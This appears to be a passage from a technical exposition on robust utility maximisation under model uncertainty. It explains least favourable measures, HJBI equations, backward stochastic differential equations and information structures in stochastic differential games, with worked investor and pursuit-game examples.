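In the log example, the worst model has the lowest drift in the set. The worst model is the same for an investor with a different utility function, by a theorem in Schied (2003), *Optimal investments for robust utility functionals in complete market models*.

The theorem applies to a complete market, where an investor can produce any payoff by trading and exactly one pricing measure exists. The price density of an outcome is its probability under the pricing measure divided by its probability under a model P. It is low when a dollar in that outcome is cheap relative to how likely the outcome is. Anyone who maximises expected utility under P buys more wealth where the price density is lower, whatever her utility function.

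Schied calls a model P* in the set least favourable if, for every threshold t, it gives the event "the price density is at most t" the lowest probability of any model in the set, where the price density is computed with P* itself. Cheap outcomes are therefore as unlikely under P* as they can be under any model in the set. An investor who optimises under P* is wealthiest in those outcomes, so P* is also her worst case. Both halves of the saddle-point condition therefore hold, whatever her utility function or starting wealth.

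For a stock with uncertain drift, Schied proves that a least favourable model exists if the volatility is a known function of time, the permitted drifts at each date form a closed, bounded and convex set that does not depend on past prices, and both the volatility and the permitted drift nearest to the bank rate vary continuously over time. The least favourable model has that nearest drift, which is 4% (phi = −0.1) in the running example. (With several stocks, "nearest" is measured after dividing by volatility.) An investor with power utility and gamma = 3 cuts her holding from 1/2 to 1/3. In the worst case, her portfolio is then worth as much to her as a guaranteed return of 0.67% a year above the bank rate, compared with 0.5% if she had kept the larger holding.

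The proof shows that the worst-case model is the closest in the set to the pricing measure by every convex measure of distance. Under the pricing measure the stock earns no more on average than the bank, so an investor can gain less by trading when the model is closer to it. For log utility the relevant distance is relative entropy, which equals the guaranteed growth. In the example the worst-case Sharpe ratio is 0.2, so the guaranteed growth is half its square, or 2% a year. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (Aboussalah, 2026) proves the same identity for a log investor in a one-period market whose set of possible models is a relative-entropy ball.

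Schied took the idea of a least favourable measure from robust statistics, where Peter Huber and Volker Strassen had used it in 1973 to design tests between whole sets of hypotheses. Their theorem supplies such a measure whenever the highest probabilities that the set assigns to events satisfy

u(A or B) + u(A and B) ≤ u(A) + u(B),

together with some technical conditions. The drift example does not fit this theorem and needs its own proof, but other natural sets do fit.

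One of them contains every model under which no event is more than a fixed factor likelier than under the reference model. Schied gives a formula for the price density in this case. In the running example, with a one-year horizon and a factor of 1/0.95, the worst-case model makes every outcome below the best 30% about 5% likelier and takes that probability from the very best outcomes. The robust investor's final wealth then rises with the stock until the stock has beaten the bank by about 15%, and is flat beyond that. The form of protection thus depends heavily on the model set, since she holds less stock when the set bounds the drift but gives up the extreme gains when it caps the probabilities.

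In another of Schied's examples, the investor knows the pricing measure and the distribution of one quantity, such as the stock price at the end of the year, but nothing else about the true model. Her best payoff depends on that quantity alone, so it has the same expected utility under every model in the set.

Least favourable measures do not always exist. Föllmer and colleagues discuss a market where volatility depends on the current stock price. Low drift and high volatility both reduce the investor's utility, so the drift nearest to the bank rate may not be the worst if it keeps the price away from volatile levels, since this may help her more than the low drift hurts. The robust problem sometimes still reduces to an ordinary one under a single model, but that model changes with the utility function and the starting wealth. The converse of Schied's theorem explains this dependence, because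 a model that works for every utility function and every starting wealth must be least favourable.

Where such a measure exists, it is useful beyond expected utility. *Cost-efficient Payoffs under Model Ambiguity* (2022) applies it to investors whose preferences depend only on the payoff's probability distribution. It also shows that a weaker condition on the measure is enough in some cases, including one based on second-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one payoff above another only when all risk-averse investors agree.

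### Saddle points in incomplete markets

Real markets are incomplete, so investors cannot hedge every risk and many pricing measures fit the traded prices. Tevzadze and Toronjadze credit Marie-Claire Quenez with showing in 2004 that the robust problem has a saddle point in such a market under suitable conditions. She solves a dual problem, a joint minimisation over models and generalised pricing measures, and recovers the investor's strategy from the solution.

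Föllmer and colleagues describe a later extension that also allows penalties. They assume that the market offers no arbitrage (riskless profit from nothing) and that no model gives a positive probability to an event that the reference model rules out. Marginal utility must be infinite at zero wealth and fall to zero as wealth grows. The models whose penalty stays below any given level must form a compact set, so that a sequence of ever worse models cannot converge to a limit outside it. Finally, the best expected utility must be finite under every model equivalent to the reference model, and utility must not grow almost in proportion to wealth when wealth is large. Log and power utility meet the requirements on utility. Under these conditions, max-min equals min-max, and the investor has an optimal strategy that forms a saddle point with a worst-case model.

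The worst-case model in this theorem can depend on the utility function and on starting wealth. It can also assign zero probability to events that are possible under the reference model. An investor who optimised under it would then have no reason to protect herself in those events, so some of her best replies to it would not be robust. Föllmer and colleagues solve this by having her treat the optimal payoff as a claim she must cover, using a strategy whose final wealth is at least that large with probability one under the reference model. This problem cannot arise with a bounded drift, because all the models then assign zero probability to the same events.

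Backhoff Veraguas and Fontbona drop the usual compactness condition, which fails for some simple model sets, such as those that fix only the average values of a few quantities. They prove that max-min still equals min-max and that an optimal strategy still exists, without needing a worst-case model. Their results don't cover log utility, because they require utility to be zero at zero wealth, but the log example shows how the two values can agree when no model is worst. Suppose the excess return can be anything above 4%, up to 8%, but not 4% itself. Holding w = 1 still guarantees 2% a year, and the upper value is also 2%, because the model chooser can pick an excess return arbitrarily close to 4%. Proving that w = 1 is optimal takes a sequence of models with excess returns approaching 4%, because no single model is enough.

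## How the saddle point is computed

The saddle points in the previous section came from guessing a solution and checking two inequalities. Dynamic programming finds them without a guess by working backwards from the end of the investment period, which leads to the HJBI equation. This method suits Markov markets, in which a few current quantities, such as wealth and the interest rate, contain all the information relevant to the future. Other markets require backward stochastic differential equations (BSDEs).

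### The game over one short interval

Let V(t, x) be the value of the game to an investor who has wealth x at time t. At the end of the period no decisions remain, so V(T, x) = U(x). At any earlier time, the investor picks w and the model chooser picks phi for a short interval dt. Wealth then moves from x to x + dX, and both players face the same game with a little less time left. If they play it well from there, it is worth V(t + dt, x + dX), so

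V(t, x) = max over w of [ min over phi of E_phi V(t + dt, x + dX) ].

Wealth has drift x(r + w(b + s·phi)) and variance x²w²s² per unit of time. By Itô's lemma, V therefore changes at the average rate

V_t + x(r + w(b + s·phi))·V_x + ½·x²w²s²·V_xx,

where the subscripts mark partial derivatives. V(t, x) stands on both sides of the first equation and cancels, which leaves

V_t + max over w of [ min over phi of { x(r + w(b + s·phi))·V_x + ½·x²w²s²·V_xx } ] = 0.

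This is the HJBI equation. The expression in curly brackets, the Hamiltonian, is the payoff of a game that lasts one instant. Extra return raises it in proportion to V_x, the value of another dollar, and variance lowers it because V_xx is negative for a risk-averse investor. The original game over whole strategies and models thus splits into a game over two numbers at each point (t, x) and one differential equation that links the points.

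If the model chooser committed to phi first in every interval, the equation would contain min-max instead of max-min and could have a different solution. The Isaacs condition requires the two to be equal at every state and for all values of the derivatives, so both orders of commitment give the same equation. Ciccarella and Russo (2025), in *Verification theorem related to a zero sum stochastic differential game*, prove that this condition is equivalent to the existence of a saddle point in every instantaneous game, provided that the Hamiltonian is continuous in the controls and each player chooses from a closed and bounded set.

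The investment game meets the Isaacs condition, which requires the Hamiltonian to have the same value whichever player moves first. Consider the case where b exceeds s·a. If the investor moves first, the model chooser answers any positive w with phi = −a, so the investor optimises against an excess return of b − s·a. If the model chooser moves first, the investor's best reply to phi adds an amount proportional to (b + s·phi)² to the Hamiltonian, which the model chooser minimises with phi = −a. Both orders lead to the same w and phi because the Hamiltonian is concave in w and linear in phi. The condition can fail when the model chooser also controls volatility. Even when it holds, the whole game may lack a value if the players cannot react to each other.

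### Power utility with a bounded drift

For power utility the equation has a solution in closed form, and the shape of V follows from a scaling argument. An investor who starts with twice the wealth and follows the same fractions ends with twice the wealth on every price path. Her utility is then 2^(1 − gamma) times as large under every model. The same factor must apply to V, so

V(t, x) = f(t)·x^(1 − gamma)/(1 − gamma), with f(T) = 1.

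Differentiating gives V_x = f·x^(−gamma) and V_xx = −gamma·f·x^(−gamma − 1). Put into the Hamiltonian, these leave

f·x^(1 − gamma)·[ r + w(b + s·phi) − gamma·w²s²/2 ].

The factor in front is positive, so the players fight only over the square bracket, which no longer contains wealth. Against a positive w the model chooser picks phi = −a. The bracket becomes r + w(b − s·a) − gamma·w²s²/2, a parabola in w that peaks at

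w = (b − s·a)/(gamma·s²).

When b exceeds s·a, this is Merton's rule with the excess return reduced by s·a. If b lies between −s·a and s·a, any long or short position has a worst-case expected return below the bank rate, so the investor holds no stock.

At the peak the bracket equals

R = r + (b − s·a)²/(2·gamma·s²),

and the HJBI equation shrinks to an ordinary differential equation, f′ = −(1 − gamma)·R·f, with the solution f(t) = exp((1 − gamma)·R·(T − t)). Substituting it back gives V(t, x) = U(x·e^(R(T − t))). The game is therefore worth as much to the investor as an account that pays R with certainty.

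With gamma = 3 and a = 0.1, the formula gives the same fraction of 1/3 as Schied's least favourable model. The table adds other bounds, and its last two columns show what each portfolio is worth in its worst case, as a certain return above the bank rate in percent a year:

| Bound a | Worst excess return | Robust fraction | Robust portfolio | Merton's 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
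| 0.1 | 4% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |

At a = 0.2, one standard error of the drift after 25 years of data, an investor who keeps Merton's fraction would do worse in the worst case than with a bank account.

### Returns that depend on the economy

Expected returns probably change with interest rates or share valuations. V then needs an extra argument for each such variable, and the HJBI equation gains derivatives with respect to it. The model chooser also has more influence, because phi shifts the drift of every variable that the same noise drives.

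In this example, a rise in the stock price tends to lower its later expected return, so c, the change in the value of a log investor's future opportunities per unit of noise, is negative. The terms of the Hamiltonian that contain phi add up to phi·(w·s + c), so the model chooser reacts to her total exposure to the noise, w·s + c, and not only to her exposure through the stock. With b = 6%, s = 20% and a = 0.2, she would hold w = 0.5 if c were zero. If c is −0.15, her total exposure at w = 0.5 is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the model chooser prefers a high drift, and she wants more stock. The saddle point is w = 0.75 and phi = −0.15. Her total exposure there is zero, so every phi is equally bad for her, and w = 0.75 is her best reply to an excess return of 3%. A robust log investor must therefore take changes in future opportunities into account, although a log investor without model uncertainty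 ignores them.

In some markets with many such quantities, the equation still has an explicit solution. *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026) treats an investor whose returns depend on economic factors with drifts that are linear in the factors' levels. The paper uses a duality between exponential averages and relative entropy to turn her problem into a game, and shows that the game satisfies the Isaacs condition. The solution comes from a matrix Riccati equation, which is an ordinary differential equation with a quadratic term and can be solved quickly by computer. As the investor's sensitivity to risk goes to zero, her portfolio approaches the Kelly portfolio, which a log investor who trusts her model would choose.

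### Verification theorems

The derivation above assumed that V exists and has the derivatives that Itô's lemma needs. A verification theorem instead starts from a function v that solves the equation, with controls w* and phi* that form a saddle point of the Hamiltonian. It shows that v is the value of the game and that the controls are a saddle point of the whole game.

The worked example shows how. With gamma = 3 and a = 0.1, Itô's lemma gives the average rate of change of v(t, X_t) for any w and phi. It is a positive number times

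w(b + s·phi) − 3w²s²/2 − 0.0067.

If the investor holds w = 1/3, this equals (phi + 0.1)/15, which is never negative while phi stays within its bound. So whatever the model chooser does, v(t, X_t) does not fall on average. Since it equals U(X_T) at time T, the investor's expected utility is at least v(0, x). If the model chooser plays phi = −0.1, the expression equals −0.06·(w − 1/3)², which is never positive, so no strategy gives the investor expected utility above v(0, x). These two bounds are the saddle-point inequalities.

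Such a theorem can confirm a candidate solution but does not produce one. Applying it requires checking that v equals U at time T and is smooth enough for Itô's lemma, that the controls form a saddle point of the Hamiltonian in every state, and that the wealth equation has a solution when both players use them. The noise in v(t, X_t) must also average to zero. Strategies that keep doubling the stake after each loss violate this condition, and a cap on w rules them out.

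Liang and colleagues base their solution on the same idea. Their investor updates her estimate of the drift as prices come in. They look for a function of time, wealth and observed prices that would pass this kind of test, which leads to the HJBI equation. Because this equation has a complicated structure, they replace it with a modified one that is easier to analyse.

### Value functions with kinks

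Some value functions lack the derivatives that appear in the equation. Noise in wealth usually smooths out kinks in the value function, but an investor can remove that noise by holding no stock.

Suppose the interest rate is zero and the investor has a target of $100. A dollar below the target is worth 2 units of utility to her and a dollar above it is worth 1, so U has a kink at 100. If a is at least 0.3, the model chooser can set the excess return to zero. Since U is concave, no strategy then gives her higher expected utility than keeping her money in the bank. Keeping wealth x in the bank guarantees U(x), so V(t, x) = U(x) at every date. V therefore has the same kink as U, and V_x does not exist at $100.

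Viscosity solutions, which Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in the 1980s, extend the equation to such points. At a kink, one replaces V with smooth functions that touch it there. The left side of the HJBI equation must be at least zero for a function that touches V from above, and at most zero for one that touches from below. A smooth function that touches V from above at $100 has a slope between 1 and 2 there and does not change with time. It meets the first condition because the investor can always choose w = 0, which makes the Hamiltonian zero. The kink is concave, so no smooth function can touch it from below, and the second condition holds automatically.

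Fleming and Souganidis proved the main result of this kind, which Possamaï, Touzi and Zhang (2018) review in *Zero-sum path-dependent stochastic differential games in weak formulation*. In Fleming and Souganidis's formulation, one player may respond to the other's control, and the lower and upper values are viscosity solutions of the max-min and min-max equations. If the Isaacs condition holds and the equation has only one viscosity solution, the two values are equal.

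The result gives the value of the game but no strategy. The formula for w contains V_x and V_xx, which may not exist for a viscosity solution, so Ciccarella and Russo note that such a solution does not directly lead to a verification theorem. Their own theorem needs less smoothness than the classical ones. The candidate must have a continuous first derivative in the state and be the limit of smoother functions that solve nearby equations, but it needs neither a time derivative nor a second derivative. The coefficients may also jump over time, as when a market changes regime. But the theorem does not allow either player to control the volatility of the state, and an investor controls the volatility of her wealth through w. For log utility there is a way around this restriction, which the backward method also uses.

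### Expected utility as the start of a backward equation

A backward equation fixes a random final value, and the task is to find where the process must start. Suppose the final value is Z_T², the square of the noise at time T. The best forecast of it at time t is Y_t = Z_t² + (T − t), and this forecast follows

dY = K dZ, with K = 2Z.

The equation has two unknowns, the process Y and its sensitivity K to the noise. Without K it would have no solution that uses only information available at time t. (Most authors write Z for the sensitivity. The letter K keeps it apart from the noise.)

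The general form is dY = −g dt + K dZ, where the driver g may depend on Y and K. In a financial example from Øksendal and Sulem's 2014 survey, a trader must end with a prescribed random payoff. Y is the wealth she needs at each date, and K/(s·Y) is the fraction of it she must hold in the stock. They also state that the equation has exactly one solution if the driver changes at most in proportion to changes in Y and K, and if both the final value and the driver have finite variance.

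To use this in the investment game, measure wealth in units of the bank account, which removes r, and let the model chooser pay a penalty rho(phi) per unit of time. Fix w and phi, and consider

dY = −(rho(phi) + phi·K) dt + K dZ, with Y_T = U(X_T).

Substituting dZ = phi dt + dZ^phi cancels the term phi·K and leaves dY = −rho(phi) dt + K dZ^phi. Under the model that phi produces, the noise dZ^phi averages to zero, so

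Y(0) = E_phi[ U(X_T) + ∫ rho(phi) dt ].

Y(0) is the payoff of the penalised game. Its equation is written entirely under the reference model, and the change of probability enters only through the term phi·K. The investor maximises Y(0) and the model chooser minimises it. The argument does not require the market to be Markov.

### The two first-order conditions

The model chooser's best reply follows from the comparison theorem, which Øksendal and Sulem prove in the survey. If two backward equations have the same final value and one has a driver that is never larger, then its solution is never larger either. The model chooser therefore minimises rho(phi) + phi·K separately at every instant, and the condition is

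rho′(phi) + K = 0.

If K is positive, the investor gains when the noise is positive. The model chooser then lowers the mean of the noise until the marginal penalty equals the marginal harm to the investor.

The investor's condition uses one more process. Let p be the value of an extra dollar at time t, weighted by how much likelier the model chooser has made the current path. At the end p equals G_T·U′(X_T), where G_T is the likelihood ratio, and before that it is the forecast of this quantity, so dp = q dZ for some process q. A dollar moved from the bank to the stock earns b dt + s dZ over the next instant. Multiplying by the value of a dollar, p + q dZ, and averaging gives (b·p + s·q) dt. If this were positive she should hold more stock, and if it were negative she should hold less, so at the optimum

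b·p + s·q = 0.

Øksendal and Sulem derived both conditions in 2011 from a stochastic maximum principle, which forms a Hamiltonian from the state equations and sets its derivative with respect to each player's control to zero. The conditions are necessary at a saddle point, but they are sufficient only under concavity assumptions, because a derivative can also be zero at a control that is not the player's best choice. If the model chooser sees only part of the market, K in its condition is replaced by the average of K given what it sees.

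The investor's condition makes p a constant multiple of the density of the pricing measure relative to the reference model. Dividing by G_T shows that marginal utility is proportional to the price density under the worst-case model, as it is for an ordinary investor who believes that model.

### Quadratic penalties

With the relative-entropy penalty, rho(phi) = theta·phi²/2, the model chooser's condition gives phi = −K/theta. Putting this back into the driver leaves −K²/(2·theta), so the equation becomes

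dY = K²/(2·theta) dt + K dZ, with Y_T = U(X_T).

It is quadratic in K. An exponential change of variable removes the quadratic term, which is why the penalty acts like additional risk aversion.

For a log investor with constant b and s, the solution is log wealth plus a known function of time, so K = w·s. The model chooser's condition becomes theta·phi = −w·s. The investor's condition requires the relative sensitivity of p to equal −b/s, which is −0.30 here. G_T contributes phi to that sensitivity and marginal utility contributes −w·s, so phi − w·s = −0.30. With theta = 2, the two equations give phi = −0.1 and w = 1, the saddle point of the penalised game in the previous section. With theta = 1, the case that Øksendal and Sulem solve, they give phi = −0.15 and w = 0.75.

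The method also works for that case outside Markov markets. When b and s depend on the price history in any bounded way, Øksendal and Sulem find that the worst-case likelihood ratio is proportional to the square root of the density of the pricing measure. The worst-case model therefore lies halfway between the reference model and the pricing measure on a logarithmic scale. With constant coefficients, for example, phi = −0.15 is halfway between 0 and −0.30.

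The standard existence theorem does not cover a quadratic driver, because the driver's slope in K is unbounded. Delarue and Lavigne (2026), in *Robust mean field control*, recount how the theory first covered only bounded final values and was later extended to unbounded ones with enough finite exponential averages. For the investor, the average of exp(−U(X_T)/theta) has to be finite. With log utility this is the average of X_T^(−1/theta), which is finite for any constant holding. With gamma = 3 it is the average of exp(1/(2·theta·X_T²)), which is infinite for every constant holding except zero. The model chooser can then push the payoff below any level, even with the penalty added, and the robust problem fails unless the penalty grows with the investor's losses. A bound on phi prevents this, because the driver is then −a·|K|, which grows only in proportion to |K|.

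*A Maximum Principle for Markov Regime-Switching Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Games and Applications* (Menoukeu-Pamen and Momeya, 2014) extends the method to economies that switch at random times between regimes, such as a boom and a recession. Robust utility maximisation with an entropy penalty again leads to a quadratic backward equation, with extra terms for the switches. Menoukeu-Pamen and Momeya also solve an insurance company's investment problem under model uncertainty, and give explicit strategies for the case of exponential utility and two regimes.

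### The theorem of Hamadène and Lepeltier

Possamaï and colleagues credit Said Hamadène and Jean-Pierre Lepeltier with a general way to go from the game at each instant to the whole game. Suppose the players influence only the drift of the state and a running payoff, which accrues over time. The volatility may depend on the state's past, but not on the players' actions. For each value of K, the players face an instantaneous game whose payoff is K times the drift plus the running payoff, and F(K) is the value of that game.

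Under technical conditions, and if max-min equals min-max in the instantaneous game, the theorem shows that the whole game has a value, which is the starting point Y(0) of the backward equation with driver F. It also shows that a saddle point of the instantaneous game, evaluated at the current K at every moment, is a saddle point of the whole game. If the investor departs from her part of the saddle point, the driver cannot rise, so by the comparison theorem Y(0) cannot rise either, and if the model chooser departs, neither can fall.

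Possamaï and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a pursuit game. A pursuer and an evader move along a line, each choosing a drift of at most 1 in either direction and subject to its own independent noise. The pursuer wants to minimise the expected squared gap between them at time T, and the evader wants to maximise it. At the saddle point, the pursuer always heads towards the evader and the evader always heads away, both at full speed. Their drifts cancel, so only the noise changes the gap, and if they start together the expected squared gap is 2T. The game can have no value when the players base their decisions on the underlying noise instead of the positions.

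The portfolio game does not seem to fit the theorem, since w multiplies the noise in wealth. For log utility the difficulty disappears, because expected log wealth is the sum of growth rates over time:

E_phi log X_T = log x + E_phi ∫ [ w(b + s·phi) − w²s²/2 ] dt.

The state can now be the stock price, whose volatility nobody controls, and w appears only in the running payoff. The instantaneous game has the payoff

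w(b + s·phi) − w²s²/2 + phi·K.

If b and s are constant, K is zero. With a = 0.1, this is the log investor's game from the previous section, so F is 2% a year and the value of the game is log x + 0.02T. If b and s depend on the price history, K measures how the noise changes future growth, and it has the same role as c in the example with a changing economy. The theorem still applies as long as w, b and s are bounded.

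When the players control volatility, Possamaï and colleagues replace the backward equation with a second-order version. They have to assume that the coefficients are bounded and depend smoothly enough on the path.

### Comparing the two methods

In a Markov market the methods describe the same object, with Y_t equal to V(t, X_t) and K equal to x·w·s·V_x, the change in value per unit of noise. The methods differ in what they require and what they produce.

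| | Dynamic programming | Backward equations |
|---|---|---|
| Market | A few state variables describe it | It may depend on the whole price history |
| Equation | Partial differential equation in time and state | Stochastic equation solved from a final value, often coupled to the wealth equation |
| Main requirements | Isaacs condition, and a smooth solution if a strategy is wanted | Isaacs condition, uncontrolled volatility or concavity, and limits on how fast the driver grows |
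| Result | The value and the best controls in every state | The value at the start and the best controls along each path |
| Main difficulty | The work grows exponentially with the number of state variables | K is hard to compute |

An investor with one or two state variables will usually prefer dynamic programming, because it gives her a rule she can tabulate in advance. The backward method is better for proving that a saddle point exists, because it does not need derivatives of the value function.

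### Numerical methods and extensions

Most HJBI equations have no closed-form solution. A computer can solve one on a grid if the state has two or three components, but with five components and 100 grid points for each, the grid has ten billion points at every time step. Recent work therefore approximates the value function with neural networks.

*Solving nonconvex Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs equations with PINN-based policy iteration* (2025) alternates between two steps. The first fixes both players' feedback controls, which makes the equation linear, and trains a network until the equation nearly holds at sampled points. The second recomputes the controls from the trained network's gradient. The error analysis distinguishes the error due to imperfect training from the error due to computing the controls with an approximate gradient.

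Upper and lower bounds show an investor how far a numerical answer can be trusted. *Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) encloses the solution between two such bounds. It studies reachability, meaning which states a noisy system can reach with a given probability, but the idea carries over to portfolios. Any rule for the investor gives a guarantee, any rule for the model chooser gives a cap, and the value of the game lies between them. Improving each rule in turn raises the guarantee and lowers the cap. In the running example with log utility and a = 0.1, starting from w = 1.5 and phi = 0 gives a guarantee of 1.5% and a cap of 4.5% a year. One round of improvement brings both to 2%. In harder problems, the remaining gap shows how much a better calculation could still add. The monotone bounds hold when each step is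 solved exactly, so a neural approximation needs a separate check.

Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns good decisions by trying them. In *Reinforcement Learning Framework For Stochastic Optimal Control Problem Under Model Uncertainty*, Hou, Wei and Wang (2025) let the agent draw its action at random from a distribution and reward it for spreading its choices. The opponent picks the worst probability distribution over the unknown parameters from a given set, so the model uncertainty differs from a drift distortion. The worst case inside the agent's optimisation is an obstacle, which Hou and colleagues remove with Sion's minimax theorem. The theorem equates max-min and min-max when the payoff is concave in one player's choice and convex in the other's, and at least one player chooses from a compact set. After the exchange, the agent faces an ordinary learning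 problem under one distribution of the parameters. In the cases they work out, the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, and the uncertain parameter either takes two values or is uniformly distributed. The best random action is then normally distributed, and it approaches the usual deterministic one as the reward for exploration goes to zero.

Suppose the log investor explores by maximising her worst-case growth rate plus alpha times the entropy of her random holding w. With a = 0.1, w is normal with mean 1 and variance alpha/s², and the randomness lowers her growth rate by alpha/2 a year. If alpha is 0.0004, the standard deviation of w is 0.1 and she gives up 0.02 percentage points of growth a year, a small loss for the information she gains. But she still has to make the hardest choice herself, which is the set of distributions over which the opponent optimises.

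Delarue and Lavigne extend the game to mean-field problems, in which the cost depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, as the variance of final wealth does. A central planner minimises the cost while Nature reweights the outcomes and incurs an entropy penalty. Nature may also change the discount rate, so its weights need not add up to one. To prove that a saddle point exists, they first restrict both players' choices so that Sion's theorem applies, then show that a loose enough restriction does not affect the solution. The saddle point is unique and is characterised by coupled forward and backward equations. The proof requires dynamics linear in the state and the control, and suitably convex costs. Delarue and Lavigne also treat a competitive version with a continuum of players who are uncertain about how the others affect them, as fund managers might be when many of them hold the same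 stocks.

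## Who moves first and what each player can see

In the log investor's game, the best holding (w = 1) and the worst drift distortion (phi = −0.1) are both constants, so it makes no difference what either player can observe. In most games the available information matters, and "max over strategies of min over models" has no definite meaning until one specifies what each player may base a decision on. In continuous time both players move at every instant, and a player might see the underlying noise, the state produced by the noise and both players' actions (for an investor, prices and wealth), or the opponent's actions. Each choice allows different strategies and can change the lower and upper values, even when the Isaacs condition holds.

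### Two points on a line

The standard example comes from the mathematician Rainer Buckdahn. Possamaï and colleagues simplify it to a general form of the pursuit game described in the previous section. Two points start together on a line. A pursuer steers one with a drift p between −1 and 1, and an evader steers the other with a drift e in the same range. At time T their positions are

X = ∫ p dt + c·W1 and Y = ∫ e dt + c·(rho·W1 + √(1 − rho²)·W2),

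where W1 and W2 are independent Brownian motions, c is the size of the noise, and rho is the correlation between the noises of the two points. The payoff is the expected squared gap E(X − Y)², which the pursuer minimises and the evader maximises. A fund manager who has to stay close to an index with an unknown drift is in much the same position as the pursuer.

The players' controls, p and e, enter the Hamiltonian as p·z1 + e·z2, where z1 and z2 are the derivatives of the value with respect to the two positions. The game meets the Isaacs condition because each player controls only one term. The pursuer can make its term −|z1| and the evader can make its term |z2|, whoever moves first.

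Now suppose the players use open-loop controls, so each drift can depend only on the noise so far. An open-loop control is a complete plan, made in advance, for every path the noise might take.

For the lower value, the evader announces its plan and the pursuer replies. The pursuer can simply copy the evader's drift, p = e. The drifts cancel and the gap is pure noise:

X − Y = c(1 − rho)·W1 − c√(1 − rho²)·W2.

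Its variance at time T is c²T[(1 − rho)² + (1 − rho²)] = 2(1 − rho)c²T, so the lower value is at most 2(1 − rho)c²T.

For the upper value, the pursuer announces its plan first. The evader computes the pursuer's expected displacement, m = E ∫ p dt. If m is zero or positive, the evader moves left at full speed for the whole period, and otherwise it moves right. The expected gap then has size |m| + T. Since the average of a square is at least the square of the average, the payoff is at least T² whatever plan the pursuer announces.

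With c = 1, rho = 0 and T = 4, the lower value is at most 8 and the upper value at least 16, so the game has no value. The two bounds rule out a value whenever T exceeds 2(1 − rho)c², which is 2 here.

The lower value is exactly 8. Suppose N is the noise part of the gap, and the evader's plan e is to move left when N is positive and right when N is negative. The payoff is convex in the pursuer's plan, so copying e is the best reply if no small change away from it lowers the payoff. Moving from e towards another plan q changes the payoff at the rate 2·E ∫ N(q − e) dt. Since −N·e = |N| and q is at most 1 in size, the integrand N·q + |N| is never negative, and the pursuer cannot get the payoff below 8. The difference between the upper and lower values comes entirely from making the pursuer commit first to a plan that cannot react to the evader.

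The lower and upper values still differ without noise: with c = 0, the lower value is 0 and the upper value is at least 16. They can also differ when the pursuer is faster than the evader. In Buckdahn's original version, which Pham and Zhang (2012) present in *Two Person Zero-sum Game in Weak Formulation and Path Dependent Bellman-Isaacs Equation*, the pursuer can move at twice the evader's speed, the payoff is the expected distance, and the points start up to T apart. With T = 4 and c = 1, the lower value is at most 2.8 and the upper value is at least 4.

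### The same game when the players watch each other's position

Now suppose that each drift may depend on the positions of both points so far. Keep c = 1 and rho = 0, and write D for the gap X − Y. By Itô's lemma, D² changes at the average rate

2D(p − e) + 2.

If the pursuer always heads towards the evader at full speed, 2D·p equals −2|D|. The evader can add at most 2|D|, so the expected squared gap grows at a rate of at most 2 and is at most 2T at time T. If the evader always heads away at full speed, −2D·e equals 2|D|. The pursuer can subtract at most 2|D|, so the rate is at least 2 and the expected squared gap at time T is at least 2T. The two bounds match, so the value is 2T = 8 and the two rules form a saddle point.

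The argument that gave 16 fails here. It requires the evader to work out the pursuer's expected displacement before choosing a direction, but if the pursuer follows a rule based on positions, that displacement depends on where the evader goes. In general, as Pham and Zhang describe, any pair of their feedback rules produces the same movements as some pair of open-loop controls. But one player's rule alone corresponds to no particular open-loop control, because the actions it leads to vary with the opponent's. So even if the pursuer keeps the same rule while the evader tries alternatives, the pursuer's actions can change.

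Two reasonable feedback rules may not determine any movement at all. Possamaï and colleagues show this with the noise removed. Suppose the pursuer heads towards the evader when they are apart and stands still when they are together, while the evader heads away when they are apart and moves right when they are together. If they start together, they cannot stay together, because the evader moves off. They cannot separate either, because once there is a gap, both move in the same direction at full speed, so the gap stays constant and could never have grown from zero. No path is therefore consistent with both rules. The game has a saddle point only if the two players' rules prescribe the same drift when they meet.

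### Four ways to define the game

The oldest solution to these problems that is still in wide use lets one player respond to the other's control. Elliott and Kalton developed it in 1972 for games without noise, and Fleming and Souganidis extended it to games with noise in 1989. A strategy here maps the opponent's control to the player's own, and if two of the opponent's controls agree up to time t, the responses must also agree up to time t. This condition prevents the evader from using m, which depends on what the pursuer will do later, but still lets the pursuer copy the evader's drift, since copying requires no knowledge of the future.

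The player with the strategy has the advantage, because it can see the other's current action before choosing its own. If the investor has the strategy, the value of the game solves the min-max version of the HJBI equation, and if the model chooser has it, the value solves the max-min version. The two values are equal under the conditions of Fleming and Souganidis's theorem, given in the previous section, and in the pursuit game both are 8.

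The method has been easy to extend. Buckdahn and Li, in *Stochastic Differential Games and Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman-Isaacs Equations* (2008), use it for payoffs defined by backward stochastic differential equations. *Viscosity and minimax solutions for path-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equations in infinite dimensions* (2025) applies almost the same proof to games whose state depends on its history and has infinitely many dimensions, as an interest-rate curve does.

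The strategy-against-control formulation is less convincing as a description of what players know. Possamaï and colleagues note that opponents in a zero-sum game have no reason to reveal their controls. Even a player who watches every move sees only what the opponent does on the path that occurs, while the strategy depends on the whole control, including what the opponent would have done had the noise gone differently. The two players also have different information, so it is hard even to define a saddle point.

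Exact best replies may also be missing when a player's control has to be a function of the noise. Possamaï and colleagues give an example in which only one player matters. She chooses the volatility of a process X, between 1 and 2, to minimize the average squared difference between that volatility and a target that depends on X. Matching the target at every moment would reduce this average to zero. For a certain target function, constructed by the probabilist Martin Barlow, the matched process has a well-defined distribution, but the path of the noise does not determine its path. The player can therefore bring the average as close to zero as she likes but never reach it.

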